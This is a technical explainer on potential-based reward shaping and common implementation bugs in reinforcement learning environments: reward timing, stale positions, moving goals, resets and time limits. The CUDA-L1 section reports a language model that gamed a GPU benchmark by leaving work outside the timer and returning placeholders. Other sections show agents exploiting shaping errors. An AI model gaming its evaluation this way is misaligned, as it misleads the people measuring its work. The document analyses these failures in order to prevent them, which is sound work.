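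Changing the potential's offset by adding a constant c to every non-terminal state adds −(1 − γ)c to every reward except the last one of the episode. The two correct potentials in the corridor differ by a constant of −1, so using minus the distance gives the agent 0.01 more than the other at each step before the last, and 1 more at the last step. Conversely, adding a constant to every reward is a kind of potential-based shaping, as long as it respects the rule for terminal states. Müller and Kudenko recommend choosing the constant so that it cancels both the environment's usual reward per step and the effect of the starting estimates.

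The experiment used Q-learning on a grid, with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the true distance to the goal, so the guidance was as good as it could be. When only the goal gave a reward, the initial Q-values tested were −1, 0 and 1. For each value, only the potential with the matching constant offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

When every step gave −1 instead, the matching offset worked in some of the five runs and failed completely in others. With starting estimates of 0, the rule gives a constant of −20. Since the potential falls to 0 when an episode ends, the agent then received about 20 for any ending, including one forced by the time limit. Some runs kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. This violated no theorem, since the agents would have found the goal eventually, but to the designer, such an agent would appear to have learned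 to prefer the wrong place.

The effect also appears with neural networks. On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 at each step, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the offsets they tried, and it did best with the one that cancelled the −1. On Cart Pole, where each step earns +1, the agent's performance stayed close to zero with every offset that raised the rewards further. Both results are averages over ten training runs on small benchmark tasks, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

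### The same thing as a head start

Wiewiora's paper explains why starting values matter so much. He compares two Q-learners. The first receives potential-based shaping. The second receives only the task reward, but all its estimates for a state s start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make exactly the same updates. The first learner's error for a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

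and the second learner's estimates already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so the same terms appear in its error without any auxiliary reward.

The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to every action's estimate in a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax, which favours higher estimates without always choosing the highest.

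If the states fit in a table, as they do in the corridor, the designer can therefore leave the reward unchanged and start both estimates in cell 9 at 0.9, both in cell 8 at 0.8 and so on. Without an auxiliary reward, the designer can't compute it from the wrong state or forget its γ, and has nothing to undo after a reset. Wiewiora recommends this approach for environments with discrete states.

Choosing a potential amounts to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, which also makes the theorem less surprising. Those estimates influence what the agent tries first, and experience gradually overwrites them. Poor estimates can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results that initial estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions, while optimistic ones keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

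As Murphy notes, the equivalence holds for tables. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Shaping is still useful with a network because a designer can compute Φ from anything in the state without building it into the initial weights.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A designer may know which actions are good without knowing which states are. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends the method to potentials Φ(s, a) over states and actions. In one version, called look-ahead advice and restated by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the auxiliary reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The program therefore can't compute the reward until the agent has chosen a′.

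The terms cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. Suppose the corridor's designer gives "right" a potential of 0.1 and "left" a potential of 0 in every cell. In cell 0, the true values are 0.914 for right and 0.904 for left. The learned values are 0.814 and 0.904, so an agent that picks the higher one goes left, even though the potential favors right. The fix is to add the potential back during action selection, so that the agent compares Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) across actions. A programmer who replaces a state potential with an action potential but leaves action selection unchanged introduces a bug that the original theorem doesn't cover.

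### Potentials that change during training

A potential may also change while the agent learns, for instance because another program is estimating it. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the auxiliary reward is

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The amount the agent gives back on leaving a state must be the potential that state had when the agent entered it. In code, this means storing the number, not calling the potential function again.

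Recalculating a potential instead of storing it can make a large difference. Suppose cell 9's potential includes a bonus for not having been visited recently, so that it is 0.9 whenever the agent arrives and 0.5 by the time it leaves, while cell 8's potential stays at 0.8. If the program recalculates cell 9's potential when the agent leaves, the loop from cell 8 to cell 9 and back gives 0.091 + 0.99 × 0.292, or about 0.38, and repeating it forever gives a discounted total of about 19. If the program uses the value stored on arrival, the loop again loses 0.016.

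To test the proof, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that carried no useful information and never converged. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, one group of agents drew a random potential between 0 and 50 for each state they entered. Another group drew it between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged agents to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, both groups learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents with no shaping.

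The equivalence with starting values doesn't carry over, because a starting table can't include later changes to the potential. The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the group reaches. In a two-agent coordination game, unshaped agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials learned it more often. The random potentials contained no advice, so the improvement was due to a lucky choice of game.

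### Learned potentials

Ng and colleagues' theory suggests an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who had it would already have solved the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of that value, multiplied by a scale η (eta), and update the potential as the estimate improves. They prove convergence for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

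Their experiments on 40 Atari video games used scales from 0.5 to 10, and a scale of about 2 did best overall. The proof covers even the smallest scale, 0.5, only if γ is below a third, far lower than anyone would use for Atari. The proof gives a sufficient condition, so larger scales may still converge, but the faster learning they report comes from settings the proof doesn't cover. Their game-by-game comparison also picks the best of six scales for each game after the fact, with five runs per scale, which biases the results in the method's favor.

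In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn the potential from a model that can interpret images. The model compares two pictures of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A second model turns many of these comparisons into a score for each state. They squash that score to between 0 and 0.9 to keep it below the goal reward of 1, as their earlier analysis recommends.

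Their agent learns from a stored collection of past steps, and they recompute all the stored auxiliary rewards each time the potential changes. Devlin and Kudenko's rule would leave the old values in place, but that rule makes the terms cancel along the path the agent actually took, whereas an algorithm that learns from stored steps joins steps from different times. It might combine an arrival in cell 9 under last week's potential with a departure under today's, and the two terms would not cancel. Recomputing both terms of every step from the same version of the potential avoids this mismatch and gives the learner an ordinary fixed potential until the next change.

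The image model's judgements were often poor. Across seven robot tasks, they matched the true ordering 48% to 75% of the time, while always choosing the same picture would have scored 49.5%. Shaping with the learned potential still improved on the bare task reward in every task, though only slightly in the two where the judgements were no better than chance. A reward model learned from the same kind of judgements interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in the main comparison when its output was added directly to the task reward.

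In a further test on one task, they replaced the image model with a source of labels whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agents eventually learned to do well on the task reward over 20 runs. These agents did worse than unshaped agents at first but later overtook them, perhaps because even misleading guidance made them explore more.

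## The order of operations within one step

The shaping formula can be right and the agent can still receive the wrong reward, because the program read one of the inputs too early or too late. For a task with a goal to reach and an auxiliary reward based on distance, this order works:

```
reset():
    place the agent and choose the goal
    refresh positions and sensor readings
    old = distance(agent, goal)
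    return observation

step(action):
    apply the action and run all the physics steps
    refresh positions and sensor readings
    new = distance(agent, goal)
    arrived = new is within the goal radius
    reward = task_reward(arrived) + auxiliary(old, new)
    terminated = failed, or arrived in a task that ends there
    truncated = out of time
    old = new
    if arrived and the task continues:
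        choose a new goal
        old = distance(agent, goal)    # for a progress reward
    return observation, reward, terminated, truncated
```

The program calculates the reward after the last physics step and before it moves the goal or resets the agent. It overwrites the old distance only after using it to calculate the reward. It measures the distance again after moving the goal or resetting the agent, because the agent's own movement didn't cause those changes in distance.

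In an environment written the usual way, the same line of reward code gives a different result depending on whether it runs before or after the physics call. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* describe an alternative, introduced in version 1.0.0 in October 2024, in which the designer writes the reward as a separate function of the state, the action and the next state. The designer can still use the wrong state, but anyone reading the function can see which one it uses.

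Some ordering errors only slow learning down, while others change which policy is best. Comparing each policy's return under the error with its correct return shows which kind an error is. If the error adds the same amount to every policy's return, or multiplies every return by the same positive number, the best policy stays the best. If the agent's actions affect the size of the error, the agent may gain more by enlarging the error than by doing the task.

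### A reward that comes one step late

In *Reacher*, a task in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip close to a randomly placed target. At each step, the reward penalizes the distance from fingertip to target, plus a tenth of the squared size of the action to discourage large torques. Until version 5, both *Reacher* and another task, *Pusher*, calculated the distance from the state before the physics step. Both tasks belong to a set built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, which hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers have used, according to the Farama Foundation. The bug hardly changed the best policy, which limits how much it matters for those papers.

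Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s. If the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the correct return is

G = R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …

The late version pays for the state the agent is leaving, so the return becomes

G_late = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = R(s₀) + γG.

The agent can't influence R(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet. In an endless episode, every policy's return is therefore a constant plus γ times the correct return, so the policies keep the same ranking. At γ = 0.99, the differences between their returns shrink by 1%.

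The shaping theorem gives the same answer. The late reward R(s) equals γR(s′) + [R(s) − γR(s′)], where the first term is γ times the correct reward and the bracketed term is potential-based shaping with the potential −R.

The torque penalty in Reacher was on time, since it depends only on the current action. The late distance term therefore counted for slightly less relative to it, as if the penalty's weight had been raised from 0.1 to 0.101. This could in principle change the best policy, but only trivially.

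The delay mostly makes learning harder. With the bug, an action doesn't affect the distance term of the same step. An agent with γ = 0 would keep the arm limp, because torque is penalized and moving closer doesn't increase the immediate reward. With a larger γ, the agent has to learn the benefit of a movement from the estimated value of the next state, and that estimate is poor early in training.

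Reacher episodes stop after 50 steps, so the late version also leaves out the reward for the state after the 50th action. If the learning algorithm assumes rewards end at the time limit, the best final action is to apply no torque. This affects one action in 50 in Reacher and one in 100 in Pusher. An algorithm that bootstraps at the limit recovers the missing reward through its value estimate for the last state.

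The result is very different if the episode terminates on success. After T steps, the return is

G_late = R(s₀) + γG − γᵀR(s_T),

where s_T is the final state. The agent never receives the reward for that state. In the corridor, walking straight to cell 10 makes γG equal to 0.904 and the last term equal to 0.904 as well, so the return is 0. In terms of the shaping theorem, the potential in cell 10 is −1, which breaks the rule that a terminal state must have potential 0.

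With the task reward gone, any auxiliary reward determines what the agent does. Suppose the agent receives 0.005 for each step it spends in cell 8 or cell 9 of the corridor. This is normally safe, because hovering forever from cell 9 earns 0.5 and finishing earns 1. If all the rewards come one step late, finishing from cell 9 earns 0.005 and hovering still earns 0.5. A larger goal reward would not help, since the program never delivers it.

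The same error removes a penalty for failing. If a program had applied the penalty one step after the fall, Randløv's bicycle agent would have received no reward, positive or negative, while learning to balance.

The last reward can also be lost between the program that runs the environment and the one that trains the agent. In *Gym last reward before Done*, Bhatnagar and Elion fixed a bug of this sort in the package that connects environments made with the Unity game engine to Gym.

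If an episode terminates in a state that was worth nothing, a late reward does no harm. Several MuJoCo tasks give a robot a bonus for each step on which it is "healthy", which for some robots means keeping the body's height within a set range. Before version 5, the tasks gave this bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy.

Suppose the bonus is 1 and the episode ends as soon as the robot falls. The bug then adds one extra bonus, on the step with the fall. A robot that falls on step 100 collects 100 bonuses instead of 99, and staying up longer still increases the total. The discounted total is 1 plus γ times the correct discounted total. This is the formula for a late reward again, with nothing to subtract at the end because a fallen robot should get no bonus.

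The agent gets the same bonus on the step where it falls as on any other, so it can learn that falling is bad only from the rewards it misses afterwards. The Farama Foundation reports faster learning since the fix, which fits this explanation. The bug would be more serious if the episode continued after a fall, because a robot lying on its back would collect the same bonus as one standing up, and the bonus would give it no reason to stay upright.

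### Positions that lag behind the physics

A reward calculated after the physics loop can still use values from an earlier state. According to the *Simulation* chapter of the MuJoCo simulator's documentation, the main function for a physics step first computes everything that follows from the current state, such as contacts and forces, and then advances the joint positions and velocities. When the function returns, the joints are up to date, but the derived quantities are "outdated by one time step".

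Version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks fixed a timing bug in the dictionary of extra information that the step function returns with the observation and reward. In some tasks, this dictionary includes the robot's position and its distance from the origin. Before the fix, these values came from the derived positions and were one physics step behind. The reward did not use them, but they are convenient inputs for someone adding a reward term.

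How much the lag matters depends on the number of physics steps in each environment step. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and each of its actions lasts five physics steps of 10 milliseconds. A derived position is therefore a fifth of an environment step late. If the program computes progress from two readings that are equally late, it measures the progress correctly, but 10 milliseconds late.

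Mixing late and current readings is worse. Suppose the ant moves 5 centimetres in each environment step, or 1 centimetre in each physics step. The measured progress is 4 centimetres if the starting position is current and the final one is late, and 6 centimetres if the starting position is late and the final one is current. An auxiliary reward with this error is 20% too small or too large while the ant walks at a steady speed, and the designer may spend time tuning its weight to compensate.

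Late contact readings are riskier. If the robot touches an object during the last physics step of an environment step, the contact appears in the data one environment step later. An episode that should have ended with the touch then runs for an extra step, and the robot may fall or the time limit may expire in that step. If the episode ends for another reason on the same step as the touch, the agent never gets the reward for the touch.

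The refresh line in the pseudocode fixes the problem. In MuJoCo, the program can call `mj_forward` to recompute the derived quantities before it reads them. With five physics steps per environment step, the extra call adds at most about a fifth to the simulation time. If the reward needs only the joint positions, the program can read those directly and skip the call.

### A goal that moves before the program computes the reward

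In the AntMaze task, the ant normally receives a reward of 1 when it is within half a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. The task also has a continuing mode, in which reaching the goal does not end the episode and the program picks a new goal elsewhere in the maze.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics package, the reward in this mode was always 0, even when the ant reached the goal. The program moved the goal before computing the reward, so it compared the ant's position with the new goal. Version 4 of the task, released in September 2023, computes the reward before moving the goal.

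The fault was easy to miss because the function that checked for arrival also moved the goal, and a reader of the code would expect a check to change nothing. In version 4, the check only returns an answer, and a separate function moves the goal.

It also matters that these functions have no side effects because a training program may call them again on old steps. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* lets the program recompute the reward and the end signals for a different goal, and hindsight experience replay relies on this. That learning method treats the place the agent reached as though it had been the goal all along. If checking for arrival could move the goal, recomputing an old step might change the goal of the episode in progress.

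When the goal can move, the training program also has to track which goal each reward refers to. This should be the goal the agent saw when it chose its action. If the observation after the agent reaches a goal already contains the new goal, a program that recomputes the reward from that observation will get 0 where the agent received 1.

A reward that is always 0 is easy to notice, because the ant never learns anything. The same mistake could be harder to notice with a graded reward. AntMaze's own graded reward is minus the distance to the goal, but suppose a designer replaces it with exp(−d), where d is the distance in metres. This reward is close to 0 far from the goal and rises to 1 at the goal. Suppose also that the ant counts as having arrived when it is less than 0.45 metres away, a radius that appears in the version history.

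An ant that waits at d = 0.45 earns exp(−0.45), or 0.64, at each step. If it takes one more step, it arrives, the program moves the goal, and the reward depends on the distance to the new goal. If the new goal is 5 metres away, the ant gets exp(−5), or 0.007. The ant should therefore stop just short of the goal.

Correcting the order alone would not fix this. With the correct order, the ant gets 0.67 on the step when it arrives, because it is 0.40 metres from the old goal. But on the next step it is nearly 5 metres from the new goal, so its reward still drops to about 0.007. If the ant walks 5 centimetres per step, it needs 91 steps to get within 0.45 metres of the new goal. The table gives the returns at γ = 0.99 for an ant now waiting 0.45 metres from its current goal.

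| What the ant does | Goal moves first | Reward computed first |
|---|---|---|
| Waits there forever | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Arrives, walks to the new goal and waits there | 31.7 | 32.3 |

Waiting earns about twice as much in both columns. The ordering error accounts for only 0.66 of the difference, and the rest comes from a reward for being near the goal, which stops when the goal moves away. But the order determines whether an extra reward for arriving can make arriving worthwhile. It can if the program computes the reward first and the extra reward is more than about 31.4. If the goal moves first, no arrival reward is large enough, because the program never gives it.

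AntMaze's graded reward has the same weakness in continuing mode, even with the correct order. An ant that waits 0.45 metres from the goal loses 0.45 per step, for a total of 45, while one that reaches the goal, walks to a new goal 5 metres away and waits there loses about 199. This calculation is about the best policy, which an ant in training might not learn because standing still at the edge of the goal takes fine control.

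The designer can also keep the goal in place after the ant arrives, so the ant keeps collecting the reward for as long as it stays there. The `reset_target` option controls this, but the Farama Foundation's descriptions of it conflict. According to the release notes, setting it to true moves the goal after each arrival, but according to the task's page, it keeps the goal in place. It is worth watching the goal through one arrival before training with either setting.

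### Stored values left over from the last episode

A progress reward needs the previous step's distance to the goal, so the program has to store it. For example, *potential_reward* in OmniGibson, a simulator for household robots, computes the new potential, gives a reward equal to the stored potential minus the new one, and then stores the new one. Lower potentials are better, and the documentation suggests using the distance to the goal. At each reset, OmniGibson recomputes the potential from the new starting state.

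The formula leaves out the discount factor, which is usually harmless when the potential is a distance.

Suppose a programmer copies the step function into the corridor but forgets the reset, with a progress reward of 0.1 per cell. The last episode ended in cell 10, so the stored distance is 0. The agent starts the next episode in cell 0 and moves to cell 1, which is 9 cells from the goal. It should get 0.1, but it gets 0.1 × (0 − 9) = −0.9. In general, the first reward of an episode is wrong by

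0.1 × (final distance in the last episode − starting distance in this one).

After a success, the error is −1.0. If a time limit had cut off the last episode in cell 4, it would be −0.4.

The agent can't affect this error once the episode has begun. Moving left from cell 0 would earn −1.0 instead of 0, so moving right still earns 0.1 more. The best policy for the episode is therefore unchanged, but the estimates for cell 0 become noisy. The true values of moving right and left there differ by only 0.019. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, an error of −1.0 shifts an estimate by 0.1, more than five times that difference.

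This noise can discourage the agent from finishing if a second bug keeps the training program from marking the end of the episode. The −1.0 then appears to result from reaching the goal on the previous step, and after discounting it cancels 0.99 of the task reward of 1.

Recomputing the distance at reset works only if the position it uses is correct. Isaac Lab lists the positions of a robot's links (the rigid parts between its joints) among the data that can remain out of date after a reset. Its physics engine, PhysX, updates these positions in the same call that advances the simulation, so a program can't update them alone. A reset function that followed OmniGibson's pattern could then store a distance based on where the robot's hand was when the last episode ended. Since version 1.2, Isaac Lab has forced an update when a program reads the link states through one attribute, but this workaround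 doesn't cover cameras or contact sensors.

The Isaac Lab developers say that stale reset values can affect learning critically, depending on how often episodes end, and that the problem fades as the agent improves. This is true of a walking robot whose episodes end when it falls, because a better robot falls less often. When episodes end on success, the problem grows as the agent improves. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random takes 110 steps per episode on average and a trained agent takes ten, so the share of steps that are first steps rises from under 1% to 10%.

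A designer who adds the progress reward in a separate layer around the environment has to know when the environment resets itself. Before version 1.0.0, Gymnasium reset a finished environment within the same step when running several copies together, as Isaac Lab does. When the agent reached cell 10, the layer therefore received cell 0 instead. Version 1.0.0 moved the reset to the next step, and version 1.1 lets the designer choose either timing or turn automatic resets off.

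With the delayed reset, the layer returns the correct 0.1 on arrival and then −1.0 on the step that takes the agent from cell 10 back to cell 0. That extra step belongs to neither episode, so the training program has to leave it out. The release notes give code for doing this, but code written for the old behaviour will include the step.

A faulty reset can also produce a success without any action by the agent. Before version 4, AntMaze could place the ant inside the goal's radius at the start of an episode because the code didn't scale a distance to the size of the maze. The ant doesn't choose where it starts, so this bug gives it no reason to behave differently, but it does raise the success rate and would make a poor agent look better than it is.

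The stored distance also needs attention when the goal moves during an episode. Suppose AntMaze's continuing mode paid 1 for each arrival and 1 for each metre the ant moved towards the goal, and deducted 1 for each metre it moved away. The ant is again 0.45 metres from the goal and walks 5 centimetres per step. When it arrives, the next goal appears 5 metres away. If the program measures the distance again after moving the goal, the ant's return at γ = 0.99 is 4.02 for arriving, walking to the new goal and waiting just outside it, compared with zero for waiting where it is.

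If the program keeps the old distance of 0.40 metres, the first step towards the new goal appears to take the ant 4.55 metres further away. The ant loses 4.55 in reward on that step and earns most of it back only over the next 90 steps, when discounting has made it worth less. Arriving at the first goal is then worth −0.54 in total, even with the task reward of 1, so the ant does better by waiting outside it.

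Potential-based shaping needs the opposite treatment. When the formula includes γ, Devlin and Kudenko's rule applies, and the program should keep the potential it stored on arrival. The large loss when the goal moves then does not affect the ranking of policies, and arriving is worth exactly 1 more than waiting. Measuring the potential again after the goal moves would add a bonus for each arrival that the theorem does not cover. This would probably do no harm in AntMaze, where the ant does not choose where the next goal appears, but it could distort the choice in a task where the agent picks its next goal.

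### A clock that stops before the work is finished

A reward can also depend on how long something takes, so the timer has to stop at the right moment. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to speed up programs for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in machine learning. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 programs, each with a reference version. The reward was the running time of the reference version divided by that of the model's version, so a program that ran twice as fast as the reference earned 2.

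In Li and colleagues' first attempt at training, 82 of the 250 programs did some work that the benchmark's timer did not measure. A GPU can keep working after the program that gave it the work has moved on, and the benchmark recorded the end time before waiting for the GPU to finish. The apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold, which Li and colleagues describe as entirely artificial.

To look 18 times as fast without being any faster, a program needs about 94% of its running time to fall outside the measurement. Both this error and the one in Reacher come from measuring too early, but this one is much worse because the program's design determines how much of the work the timer misses. The highest reward therefore goes to the program that leaves the most work untimed. In Reacher, every policy's reward came exactly one step late, and no action could change that.

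The fix was to record the end time only after all of a program's work was complete. Li and colleagues found that they had to change the measurement itself because changing the instructions to the model was not enough. They later reported a mean speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 on the same 250 tasks. They also made other changes to the training, so the fall from 18 is only a rough guide to the size of the timing error.

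Users of the published code then found another version of the problem. Some programs returned a placeholder and did the real computation only when the benchmark compared the result with the correct answer, after the clock had stopped. These programs still produced the right answer, so they passed the correctness test. Li and colleagues now check that the result exists in the GPU's memory before the clock stops.

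## Rewards at the end of an episode

The guarantee for potential-based shaping relies on episodes that never end, where discounting shrinks the contribution of the agent's latest potential to zero. Training episodes do end, so the reward on the last step, and the value the learning algorithm assigns to what would have followed, can determine whether an agent finishes the task or waits beside the goal.

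### Two ways for an episode to stop

When an episode terminates, for example because the agent has reached cell 10 or a walking robot has fallen, no reward can follow, so the final state has a value of 0. If a time limit truncates the episode instead, more reward could have followed. An agent cut off in cell 9 was one step from a reward of 1, so cell 9 still has a value of 1.

The difference affects any algorithm that bootstraps. Q-learning's target, the number towards which it moves an estimate, includes the discounted value of the next state unless that state is terminal. If the time limit falls on a step from cell 8 to cell 9, the correct target is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. A program that treats the cut-off as a termination uses a target of 0, as though no reward could follow. In other episodes the same move gets a target of 0.99, so the estimate ends up between the two, depending on how often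 the time limit falls on that move.

Gym used to make this mistake easy. Its step function returned a single signal, "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The reason for the reset was in a separate dictionary of extra information, and the Farama Foundation found that many programs never used it. In July 2022 it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network), and only one handled time limits correctly. Since Gym 0.26, the step function has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The program resets the environment on either signal but drops the bootstrapped term only on "terminated".

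Some developers had suggested less disruptive changes, such as turning "done" into a number that encodes why the episode ended. The Farama Foundation rejected these because old code would have kept running with the same mistake. Code that expects four values from the step function breaks as soon as it receives five, so its owner has to look at the problem.

A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a game that lasts three minutes. The Farama Foundation counts the end of such a game as a termination and says that the agent's observation must include the time remaining. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two cases on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, standing still cost nothing, and an episode lasted at most three steps. They trained three Q-learners:

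- The first treated the time limit as a termination and couldn't see the clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there.
- The second could see the clock. It went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still.
- The third couldn't see the clock but bootstrapped at the time limit. It headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere on the grid.

The second learner is right if the three steps are part of the task, the third is right if they are only a convenience for training, and the first is wrong in both cases.

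The choice also matters in larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When the agent could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, which would be undesirable in a robot meant to keep going. When the algorithm bootstrapped at the limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. It adds that people often overlook this detail or leave it undocumented, which makes published results harder to compare.

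### The potential an agent keeps

Potential-based shaping adds γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(start) to the return over T steps. If the episode ends, the first term depends on the last state and the episode's length, and the agent's actions affect both.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first adds 100 + 10γ to the agent's return, while entering the second adds 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second state, despite its lack of task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

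The corridor has only one terminal state, but a time limit lets an episode stop in any cell. In this example, the potential is the cell number, except in cell 10, where it is 0 because the task ends there. The limit is 50 steps, and the learning algorithm treats all reward after the limit as zero. The agent can't stand still in cell 9, but if it pushes once against the wall in cell 0, walks to cell 9, and then steps back and forth between cells 8 and 9, it will be in cell 9 on step 50. It earns no task reward this way, but its auxiliary rewards add up to 0.99⁵⁰ × 9 − 0, or 5.45. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of only 0.91.

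The designer in this example set the potential to 0 at the goal but not at the time limit. Setting it to 0 in neither place would have hidden the problem. If the goal, cell 10, had a potential of 10, finishing would return 9.96 and the agent would go there. That works only because the goal happens to have the highest potential, and it would fail in a task like Grześ's.

A longer time limit weakens this exploit, because discounting reduces the potential that the agent keeps. Waiting beats finishing for limits of up to 227 steps at γ = 0.99, and up to about 2,200 steps at γ = 0.999. A longer limit had the opposite effect with the one-sided progress reward, because it gave the agent more time to collect from the loop. A smaller potential of 0.1 × cell number removes the exploit here, since waiting then returns 0.54 and finishing still returns 0.91.

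The agent can learn to wait without seeing the clock. A Q-learner that steps between cells 8 and 9 until the limit makes 21 moves from cell 8 to cell 9 in an episode. On the last one, the program records an ending without subtracting the potential. If the learner averages over all 21 moves, it values hovering from cell 9 at about −2.7. Finishing from cell 9 is worth −8, because the agent gains the task reward of 1 but loses the potential of 9. The correct value of hovering forever is −9, so one wrongly labelled step per episode is enough to make hovering look better than finishing.

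### Two repairs that don't combine

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 at whichever state ends the episode, even if a time limit ends it. Cell 9 then has a potential of 9 on an ordinary step and 0 on step 50. Müller and Kudenko give the same rule. Grześ had earlier proposed making the whole auxiliary reward 0 on the final step, but found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the last.

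Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) derive a more general condition in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. If the episode ends at step N, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ(last state) − Φ(current state) must not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. Setting the final potential to 0 is the simplest way to meet this condition when the potential depends only on the state. This also works if episodes vary in length, because N is the step on which each one ends.

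The other fix is to keep the potential at the time limit and bootstrap. The value estimate for cell 9 already includes the potential the agent would have to give back, so an accurate estimate is −8 if the agent would finish on its next step. Waiting until the limit then returns 0.99⁵⁰ × (9 − 8), or 0.61, less than the 0.91 for finishing at once.

A designer who follows both pieces of advice will subtract the potential twice. The table gives returns from cell 0 with a 50-step limit. The figures for algorithms that bootstrap assume that the value estimates are accurate and that the agent would walk straight to the goal if the episode continued.

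| Treatment of the time limit | Hover, ending in cell 9 | Stay in cell 0 | Walk straight to cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the potential, don't bootstrap | 5.45 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Set the potential to 0, don't bootstrap | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Keep the potential, bootstrap | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Set the potential to 0, bootstrap | −4.84 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Finishing is still best in the last row, but an agent that runs out of time in cell 9 does far worse than one that never left cell 0. Early in training, when most episodes run out of time, this difference would teach the agent to stay away from the goal.

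This mistake is easy to make because the environment usually computes the auxiliary reward while the learning algorithm determines whether to bootstrap, and different people may have written the two. The potential at the limit should be set to 0 if the algorithm treats the limit as the end of the task, and left unchanged if the algorithm bootstraps there. In both cases, the potential must be 0 at a true termination.

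### Why the repair looks like a punishment

With a potential of 0 in cell 10, the step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 9 = −8. Every earlier step towards the goal earned between 0.91 and 0.99. Someone reading the reward log might reasonably conclude that the large penalty on the last step discourages the agent from finishing.

But the agent can't avoid the penalty by waiting. It has already received a discounted total reward of 8.22 over the first nine steps. The −8 is worth −7.31 after discounting, so the return for the episode is 0.91, exactly the discounted value of the task reward.

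Suppose the agent in cell 9 steps back to cell 8 and forward again before it finishes. The step back gives a reward of −1.08 and the step forward gives 0.91. After discounting, the total including the final step is −8.02, compared with −8 for finishing at once. The delay loses 0.02, the same as without shaping. If the agent never finishes, it loses the full 9 in shaping rewards and never receives the 1 for finishing.

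A learner whose estimates start at 0 still treats its first arrival at the goal as a bad result, which is another reason to keep the potential between 0 and the goal reward. Giving the goal a nonzero potential would remove the −8 from the log, but it would also bring back the term that depends on where the episode stops.

### What a potential of zero takes away

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that this repair discards useful guidance. If only the goal gives a task reward and the last potential is always 0, every episode that starts in the same state and misses the goal has the same return. In the corridor, an agent that reaches cell 9 and one that never leaves cell 0 both get 0. Without the repair they would get 5.45 and 0, and the learner could tell from the difference which had come closer to the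 goal.

This objection is strongest for algorithms that learn only from the total return of an episode. Q-learning also learns from single steps, and the rewards for those still differ, since each step to the right gives a reward of almost 1. But Wiewiora's result implies that this guidance is only a head start, and it may disappear before the agent reaches a goal that is hard to find.

Cipollone and colleagues therefore leave the potentials in place and train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the auxiliary reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the task reward, and they keep its policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy if the first keeps trying every action and the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience gathered by another.

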